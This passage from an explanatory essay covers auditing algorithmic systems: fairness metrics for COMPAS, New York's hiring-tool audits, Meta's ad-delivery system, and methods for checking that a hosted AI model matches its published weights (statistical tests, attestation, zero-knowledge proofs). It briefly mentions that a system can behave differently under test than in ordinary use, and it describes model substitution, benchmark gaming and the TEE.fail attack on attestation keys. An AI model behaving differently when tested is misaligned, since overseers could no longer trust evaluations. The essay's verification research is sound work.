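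The improvement had drawbacks that the compliance figures don't show. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advertisement, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, and found that splitting the budget between groups worked better for everyone.

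They also found that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, it scores as perfectly balanced by sex. Each advertisement also counts the same, however many impressions it gets. Using Meta's public data on political advertising as a stand-in, they calculated that if the 19% of advertisements exempt from the 10% race limit were the ones with the most impressions, 78.9% of all impressions would be exempt. They have no evidence that Meta did this, but it can't be ruled out from the totals Meta publishes.

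Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, without publishing targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the result with the system off.

### When fair measures conflict

An operator with perfect data would still have to choose what to measure, and reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program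 was biased.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for everyone. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

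FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For COMPAS, the terms are:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group who reoffend
- TPR, the true positive rate: the share of reoffenders whom the program rates as high risk
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who don't reoffend whom the program rates as high risk

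Counting people shows where it comes from. Take 1,000 defendants from each of two groups with different base rates, and a program with a TPR and PPV of 0.7 for both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and rated high risk (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk (350 / 0.7 and 210 / 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk, but don't reoffend | 150 | 90 |
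| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating, although the program is equally good for both groups by the other two measures. Rewriting the code can't fix this, because a court could equalise the false positive rates only by accepting a gap in one of the other measures, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. In Broward County about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

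Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose scores match the actual chance of reoffending in every group, so that 0.6 means 60%. Then the average score of people who reoffend and the average score of people who don't cannot both be equal across groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

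No calculation can determine which measure matters most. A judge needs to know what a rating means, which favours Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's. The base rates are also open to challenge, because they come from arrests and charges. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a program can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime, much as the hospital's software predicted costs accurately but was wrong about illness.

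So whoever picks the measure has a lot of control over the verdict, particularly if they pick it after seeing the results.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City requires some employers to publish results by group. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer must post a summary with the impact ratios and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The law doesn't require employers to reach any particular ratio.

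A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, they found only 14 reports and 12 notices.

The rest did not necessarily break the law, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more influence than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies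 and need not tell anyone. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to the result, which is that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool.

The city's enforcers did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent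 Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised the handling of complaints. The department accepted most of the 13 recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself conducts the kind of audit that employers post.

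### Why the published ratios looked good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, though the employers who published reports may have been using fair ones. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though perhaps because it had stopped using the tool.

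Employers had a financial reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues calculated that breaking the law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the people suing. An employer with a good ratio doesn't take that risk by publishing it. If employers follow these incentives, the public will see mostly good ratios, however unfair the tools are.

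In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable to the nine ratios out of 386, because it counts audits, and an audit contains many ratios but needs only one low one to count. Their collection was also larger and more recent. An employers' group could accurately quote the lower figure, and a civil rights group the higher one.

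Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits themselves often couldn't support a conclusion. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. To see how much this could matter, they calculated how far a group's selection rate might move if everyone with missing data belonged to it:

lowest possible rate = known members selected / (known members + people with missing data)

highest possible rate = (known members selected + people with missing data) / (known members + people with missing data)

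Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and 50% of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no race, the true rate for Black applicants could be as low as 30%, if all 50 were Black and rejected, or as high as 63%, if all 50 were Black and selected. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. On this assumption about the missing applicants, 70% of the ratios in the audits that gave the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

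Employers can also pool their data with others that use the same tool. This gives small employers a large enough sample, but it can hide one employer's poor results. Suppose ten employers of equal size each select 50% of White applicants. Nine select 48% of Black applicants and one selects 30%. The pooled rate for Black applicants is 46.2%, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.92, including the employer whose own ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several companies' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical results.

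An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about how a tool treats people. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exemption makes sense for a single audit because a tiny sample would produce an unreliable ratio, but the smallest groups may never appear in any audit. The period an audit covers is also partly open to choice. Cen and Alur note that an audit can exclude some past data as long as it discloses the exclusion.

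For tools that give scores, the law's measure may miss disparities among the top scorers. Auditors must report how many people in each group score above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5%, nearly every interview could go to men even when half the men and half the women score above the median.

The law may have changed employers' behaviour in ways its audits don't record. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided automated tools altogether. Nobody knows whether applicants gained, because the law doesn't require employers to measure the bias of the people who replaced the software. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how these tools affect employees.

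### Making honest results easier to publish

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that when a company lacks data on people's sensitive characteristics, a trusted third party could hold that data and use it to test the company's system. A lender, for example, would send its decisions to a national statistics office. The office would match them to its own records and return only approval rates for large groups, so the lender would not learn any applicant's race.

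Airbnb has used a version of this since 2020. It gives an outside partner users' photographs and first names without their account details, and the partner records what race a viewer would probably perceive. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book a stay in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. Perceived race suits this purpose well because hosts also react to what they see, but it would be less suitable for testing a credit model that doesn't use photographs. Using a third party also creates a new store of sensitive data, so the third party needs strict limits on what it keeps and for how long.

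The conflict between measures is easier to handle. A company doesn't have to choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's if it publishes the four counts behind both for each group: people rightly and wrongly rated high risk, and people rightly and wrongly rated low risk. Anyone can then calculate any of the rates. Meta could likewise publish the number of people reached and the cost of reaching them beside its variance figures. Publishing these numbers won't end arguments about which gap matters, but it stops a company from settling them by leaving numbers out. A lender or an employer would be able to publish only the two counts for people it accepted.

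Common definitions would help with the remaining problems. In 54% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. They recommend a standard machine-readable format, a version number for each tool, and a public archive run by the enforcement agency, so that employers can't quietly replace an old audit. Imana and colleagues propose setting Meta's targets separately for large and small advertisements and counting people instead of impressions. New York could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, even if it thinks it is exempt, so that the public could tell whether an employer with no published audit uses one.

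None of these changes removes employers' fear of being sued. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish bad results and fix the tool, but rejected applicants would reasonably object that they had lost their best evidence. American lending law already has a narrow protection of this sort. If a lender tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds, applicants generally can't use the results against it in court. But the lender loses that protection if it voluntarily publishes the results, so the rule encourages lenders to test themselves but keep the results private. A better rule for hiring tools might keep a published ratio out of court for a fixed period while the employer fixes the tool, without protecting employers that hid their audits. New York City could not offer this alone, since many of the lawsuits employers fear arise under federal law.

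## How can outsiders check that what was published is true of the running system?

The public has to trust that what was published describes the running system, whether it is code, weights or measured impacts. An employer may publish an impact ratio for a tool it no longer uses, and a company may publish code or weights but run something else on its own servers.

Outsiders can't see the servers. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), Messing saw no sign that the feed code Twitter had just published was inauthentic, and a reader can seldom establish more than that. Observing feeds can sometimes show that a platform isn't running the code it published. X's 2025 code drops posts more than 48 hours old, so if volunteers' feeds had kept showing three-day-old posts, X could not have been running that code as published. The absence of such posts would prove very little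 about the rest of the code.

Published figures may come from a different version of a model than the one released. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version whose weights it released later ranked 32nd.

A company's figures can also omit some of its users. Facebook gave academics data on how its users interacted with posts and links, but mistakenly left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the error in 2021 when he compared the data with another report Facebook had published.

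A system can also behave differently under test from how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Comparing a hosted model with its released weights

Most people who use a large open-weight model send their questions to a company that hosts it. They usually can't tell whether the company has stored the weights less precisely to save money (quantisation), added a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written (a watermark), or set the model up wrongly.

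Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that needs only black-box access to the host. An auditor can't compare single answers, because an LLM picks its words partly at random. Instead, the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a copy of the released weights. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token, and then calculates:

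distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers match in 40% of positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host answer match in only 25%. The distance is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3. If the host runs the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The auditor repeatedly generates pairs of answer sets from the reference weights and measures the distance between the two sets in each pair to learn how large a distance chance can produce.

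Gao and colleagues tried this by having a model continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers for each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. It did worst on models with the mildest loss of precision. It almost always detected that a different model had replaced the original, but it detected some swaps between Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

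They then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain one or two. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's answers would have. The test can't show what caused the differences, and some may hardly matter to users. But each audit cost less than a dollar, so a consumer group could repeat it every week.

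This check is possible only because Meta released the weights. With a private model, an outsider can at best compare one service with another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell access. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three in depth.

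Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through three resellers. They also used a fingerprinting method that sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Of the 24 model services they checked, 11 failed this test and three more differed substantially from the official model. They treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. A service that passes may switch models the next day.

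Someone who used one of these resellers to measure how GPT-5 treats dialect speakers may therefore have unknowingly published results about another model. Zhang and colleagues don't consider using a shadow API misconduct in itself, but they want researchers to disclose where they got access. Their audit compares resellers with the official service, so it can't show whether the model OpenAI or Google sells is the one the company tested for its own reports.

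### Hashes and reproducible builds

Software can reduce a file of any size to a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. With the standard methods, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash.

A company can publish the hash of a secret file now and reveal the file later, and anyone can then check that it hasn't changed. If the file is small, however, someone could discover its contents early by hashing every possibility. If each of the lender's four weights lies between −10 and 10 and has one decimal place, there are 201⁴, or about 1.6 billion, possible sets. A competitor could hash them all within minutes and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

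Checking code takes one more step, because a compiler first turns source code into the machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the date. Programmers can remove these differences to make the build reproducible. Anyone can then compile the published code and compare the hash of the result with that of the program in use. The messaging service Signal lets people check its Android app this way.

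This works for an app because the user has the program on their phone. X's feed and the lender's model run on machines that outsiders can't reach, so they have nothing to compare with the published hash.

### Asking the chip

Some processors can report what they are running. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A check goes like this:

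1. The operator loads a program into the protected area.
2. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key that came with the chip.
3. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records.
4. The user compares the hash with the one the operator published, and sends a request only if they match.

The signed report is called an attestation. Apple has used attestations since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends these requests only to servers whose attestations show that they run software listed in a public log, which researchers can download and inspect. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the method slowed typical LLM queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%.

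Developers have their own reasons to want such checks, which would also reveal tampering by a company's own staff, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs each output so that people can attribute it to a specific set of weights.

The main weakness of attestation is that the operator, the party outsiders want to check, owns the machines. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that sign attestations. An operator with such a key could run one program and attest to another, though a company with a reputation to lose may not take that risk.

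### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash of the weights and a random number. When a user asks a question, the developer runs the model and records the calculation. Software turns the record into a proof that some set of weights both matches the commitment and gives this answer to this question. The user's computer can check the proof without access to the weights and without running the model.

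The check can be fast because it uses random tests. An LLM spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, of 1,000 rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications in the ordinary way. If someone supplies the supposed result, C, a checker can choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million multiplications, and a wrong table will almost certainly fail. Zero-knowledge systems use related tests on numbers that stay hidden.

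Making the proof is the slow part. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved one run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the performance figures that researchers had published by 12 August 2026. One preprint, which doesn't describe its experimental setup, reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on one processor core. At that speed a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours to prove. More hardware would shorten this, but some models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights, though it uses only some of them for each token.

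These costs may fall quickly. Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding on 11 August, wrote that practical proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. But a day later, noze concluded that people who receive a model's output have no cryptographic way to check where it came from.

Many of these systems also replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove things about. The proof then covers a close approximation of the model, not the exact calculation on the company's chips.

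A proof that reveals exact scores also can't keep the lender's simple model secret, because four scores can be enough to work out the weights. The lender would have to prove only whether each applicant had reached the threshold.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A simpler check is to repeat a calculation and see whether the result is the same. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a setup in which devices on the network record the AI servers' traffic, and a separate environment redoes some of the work and checks it against that record. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this method if they became practical.

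Repeating a calculation to check it can be efficient even when the calculation is huge. Suppose two computers run the same model through a million steps and get different results. A referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and keeps halving in this way. After about 20 comparisons, the referee has found the first step where they differ and needs to redo only that step. The method works if at least one of the two computers calculates and reports its results correctly.

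Unfortunately, computers running the same model on the same prompt often give different answers, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An LLM does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. The rest of the answer may then change too.

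In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause was that servers process several people's requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which numbers are added in the model's calculations.

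They rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. On a smaller model, this increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A host with millions of customers will be reluctant to accept that delay, and repeating the calculation on a different kind of chip may still give a different result. If a host doesn't fix the order, a different answer therefore doesn't prove that it is running a different system from the one it published, and an auditor has to use statistical tests like the one Gao and colleagues designed.

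### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, combined most of these methods in one scheme. SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind X, had invited Tang to help it release the For You feed. Tang argued that publishing only the running weights could help fraudsters and would not show which system X had released.

The scheme is mainly for developers of general-purpose models. Before a release, a developer may write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Outside auditors may test the safety case's claims, and the developer reports the results in a system card. But the public can't confirm that the auditors tested the model now on sale, or that the transcripts are complete.

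Suppose a developer releases Model 4.5, and its system card reports that the model gives equally good medical advice to people who write in a dialect. Under Tang's scheme the developer would do three things:

1. **Name the exact version.** It hashes the version it deploys and makes the hash part of the model's name. If it alters the model next month, the name changes too. It also makes the model's answers repeatable, so that anyone who later has the file can reproduce them.
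2. **Record the tests.** It runs the system card's tests in a trusted execution environment, which keeps a hash of every input, the complete transcripts and an attestation. The developer can't quietly delete the 40 worst conversations about medicine.
3. **Promise to reveal the model.** It places an identical copy in escrow, with a release condition fixed in advance. Tang's example is the point at which public models already surpass it on every risk that people are tracking. Anyone can then check the hash, repeat the dialect test and compare the answers with the transcripts.

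Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

The scheme is attractive because it ties the published figures and the model to the same hash, so a developer that lies must expect the public to find out eventually. The release condition also keeps the marginal risk low, since by then people could get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere.

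The developer could still mislead outsiders by running the dialect test ten times in private with different questions, then repeating only the most flattering version in the secure hardware. To prevent this, it would need to commit to the questions before seeing any results, or let outsiders write them. The hash should also cover the instructions and filters around the model, which can change its answers as much as new weights can. A hash in the model's name doesn't prove that the server used that file for a particular customer, so the machines that serve the public would have to produce attestations, as the test machines do.

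The release might come years after the answers that harmed someone. The developer also has an interest in arguing that the condition hasn't been met, so somebody else should decide whether it has. The scheme suits a feed less well than a chatbot, though Tang was working on a feed. X tries different settings on different users at the same time, so one hash could not describe what everyone sees.

### Making sure the figures include everyone

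Hashes can also help outsiders check impact reports. Suppose the lender publishes approval rates based on a million decisions. It gives each applicant a receipt showing the decision and the age group it recorded for her. It hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. An applicant can then confirm that her record is part of the total without seeing anyone else's. She needs only 20 other hashes to do this, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

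If the lender leaves some applicants out, and others check their receipts at random, then:

chance that someone finds a record missing = 1 − (1 − share left out)^(number of people who check)

If a lender leaves 1% of applicants off its list and 300 applicants check for their own entries, the chance that at least one finds theirs missing is 95%. The lender might drop people who seem unlikely to check, so a consumer group should recruit checkers at random from as wide a range of applicants as possible. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the published rates follow from the full list. Browsers already use this kind of checkable list to verify websites' security certificates, but New York's hiring audits and Meta's variance figures have no comparable check.

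### Letting someone inside

A simpler method is to let a trusted party inspect the system. The largest attempt involved TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, worried the US government. From 2022, TikTok had the American company Oracle host its US users' data and begin inspecting its source code. Under the plan, Oracle would also compile the code and deliver the finished app to the app stores, so it would know that the code it had inspected was the code in use.

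TikTok reported spending more than $2 billion on the plan, but the government rejected it as inadequate, partly because of the size of the code. According to the Justice Department, the code ran to 2 billion lines, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. TikTok's programmers would have kept changing the code during the review.

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, its security partner, is responsible for checking that the venture keeps to the terms agreed with the government. Oracle knows the system well, but it earns money from hosting TikTok and owns 15% of the venture. The arrangement exists to protect national security, not to tell users which posts the feed favours.

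Researchers can instead analyse a company's data without seeing it. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in 2022, as part of an international effort against online extremism that followed the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. With the initiative's software, from the non-profit OpenMined, a researcher writes an analysis using invented data with the same structure as the real data. The company approves the analysis and runs it on the real data in an environment it controls, and the researcher receives only the results. Early trials involved LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion.

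This protects users' privacy and lets outsiders choose the questions, subject to the company's approval. But the company still loads the data. If it leaves out half its users, as Facebook did by mistake, the researcher's analysis will run without errors and give the wrong answer. Attestation could at least show that the approved analysis was the one that ran.

### Who pays and who chooses

Independent auditors can inspect both code and figures, but the company often selects and pays them. New York employers choose who audits their hiring tools. Meta proposed Guidehouse as its auditor, though the Justice Department had to accept it. Under the Christchurch initiative, companies decide whether to take part. Taxpayers fund Britain's AISI, but it depends on developers for access to models whose weights are private.

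The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues left some plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

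Several things changed at once in that experiment, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It would also be harder to repeat an AI audit than a smoke measurement if the company has changed the system in the meantime. A hash of the audited version, and a copy in escrow, would let a second auditor examine the same thing as the first. (Some laws now give researchers a right to data or require audits.)

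### Musk's promise to verify X's code

On 15 July 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish X's code and to invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and "confirm that the open source code is what is running" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026). Ten days later he promised that the code would be open and under third-party audit the following month, but the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome) reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源* (2026) that X had named no auditors and described no procedure. Hutchinson, in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026), was sceptical because Musk's earlier promises of openness had fallen short.

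X released the enlarged feed code on 13 August. The announcement quoted by Social Media Today describes the code and the tool that lets users see the labels on their own posts, but doesn't mention outside reviewers. Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed academics had looked at the code before its release. Their review could help X find mistakes in the code, but reading the code doesn't establish what the servers run.

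No one has yet publicly reported doing the check Musk described. X may still arrange it, and the promise was a good one, since no other large social network has offered as much. To keep that promise, X would have to let reviewers compile the published code and compare its hashes with those of the code running on production servers they pick at random. Reviewers would also need to read the live configuration values, including those for experiments, and return without much warning, because a match in August would prove little about the feed in December. They could not check the model that ranks the real feed against a public copy, because X has published only a smaller model. But they could record the real model's hash so that later reviewers could tell whether X had replaced it.

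## What do laws require to be disclosed?

X published its feed code voluntarily. The European Union's rules for large platforms don't mention source code, as Bekavac and Mayer point out, and no American law required the release. Laws do require many other disclosures, but these cover different parts of a system and often go to someone other than the public. A regulator, a vetted researcher, a business customer and a rejected applicant may each have a right to information that the others don't receive.

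In early December 2026 the main laws and rules stood as follows:

| Law or rule | What it covers | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Main ranking criteria, risk assessments, audit reports | The public, minus confidential parts | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Internal data | Regulators and vetted researchers | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training data | The public | In force since August 2025 |
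| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, including for particular groups where appropriate | Regulators and business customers | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | The public | In force since January 2026 |
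| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | An outside auditor | Audits from 2028 |
| US federal purchasing guidance | How a vendor built and tested an LLM | The agency buying it | Issued December 2025 |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Government-owned source code, impact assessment | The public, with exceptions | In force since 2019 |
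| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | The public | In force since 2023 |

### What large platforms must tell Europeans

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27, which also applies to smaller platforms, requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in choosing what to recommend, and the reasons for their relative importance (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text). The law firm Freshfields notes that a platform need not describe every parameter. X could probably comply by explaining that it predicts each user's reactions, that a likely reply counts for more than a likely like, and that a likely report counts heavily against a post, without publishing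 the weights themselves (5, 0.5 and −234).

Articles 34 and 35 of the text that the Council of the EU (2022) adopted cover a platform's effects. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, a large platform must assess the risks its service creates, including discrimination and harm to elections, public health or children. It must consider how its recommender system contributes to them and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which may include testing and changing the algorithm. It must publish the results but can remove confidential information if it gives regulators the full version and its reasons for the cuts.

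These articles don't specify how to measure a risk, so a platform can discuss discrimination at length without reporting any rates by group. The one narrow exception in the DSA is automated moderation. Every six months, large platforms must report how accurate it is in each official EU language it handles. These reports should show whether the software wrongly removes far more posts in Hungarian than in German. Platforms don't have to publish anything similar about how their feeds rank posts.

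An independent auditor checks compliance every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't do the job for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the platform still pays the auditor directly, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

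Regulators can learn much more than the public. They can demand any data they need to check compliance. Under Article 40(3) of the Digital Services Act, they can also make a platform explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*).

Article 40 also gives vetted researchers a right to internal data. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X is Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to answer the question, and the regulator decides. The European Commission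 adopted the detailed rules only in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

A team could use this right to ask X for records of what its feed showed to speakers of different languages. Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in the article that rules out a request for source code. But the research must concern risks in the EU, so someone studying an American election could not rely on the right.

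### The fine on X

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Bellissens (2026) describes the Commission's three grounds in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The blue checkmark misled users because anyone could buy one without X properly verifying who they were. X's public archive of advertisements was slow and lacked required information, such as who had paid. X also obstructed researchers seeking data that was already public on the site, partly by forbidding them to collect it automatically.

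None of the three grounds for the fine concerned the feed's code. X was the first company the Commission fined under the act, although it has published more of that code than any other large platform. Code can't show who paid for an advertisement, and a ban on automated collection stops outsiders from measuring what users see, even if they have the code.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and give researchers free access to public data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision against it. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend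 its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission said it would defend the fine.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, including LLMs, since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request, provide a version to companies that build products on the model, and adopt a policy on copyright. It must also publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the most heavily used websites, but a developer does not have to release the data or identify individual documents. A researcher could learn that a model was trained on a certain forum, but not whether the training data included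 a particular maths test posted there.

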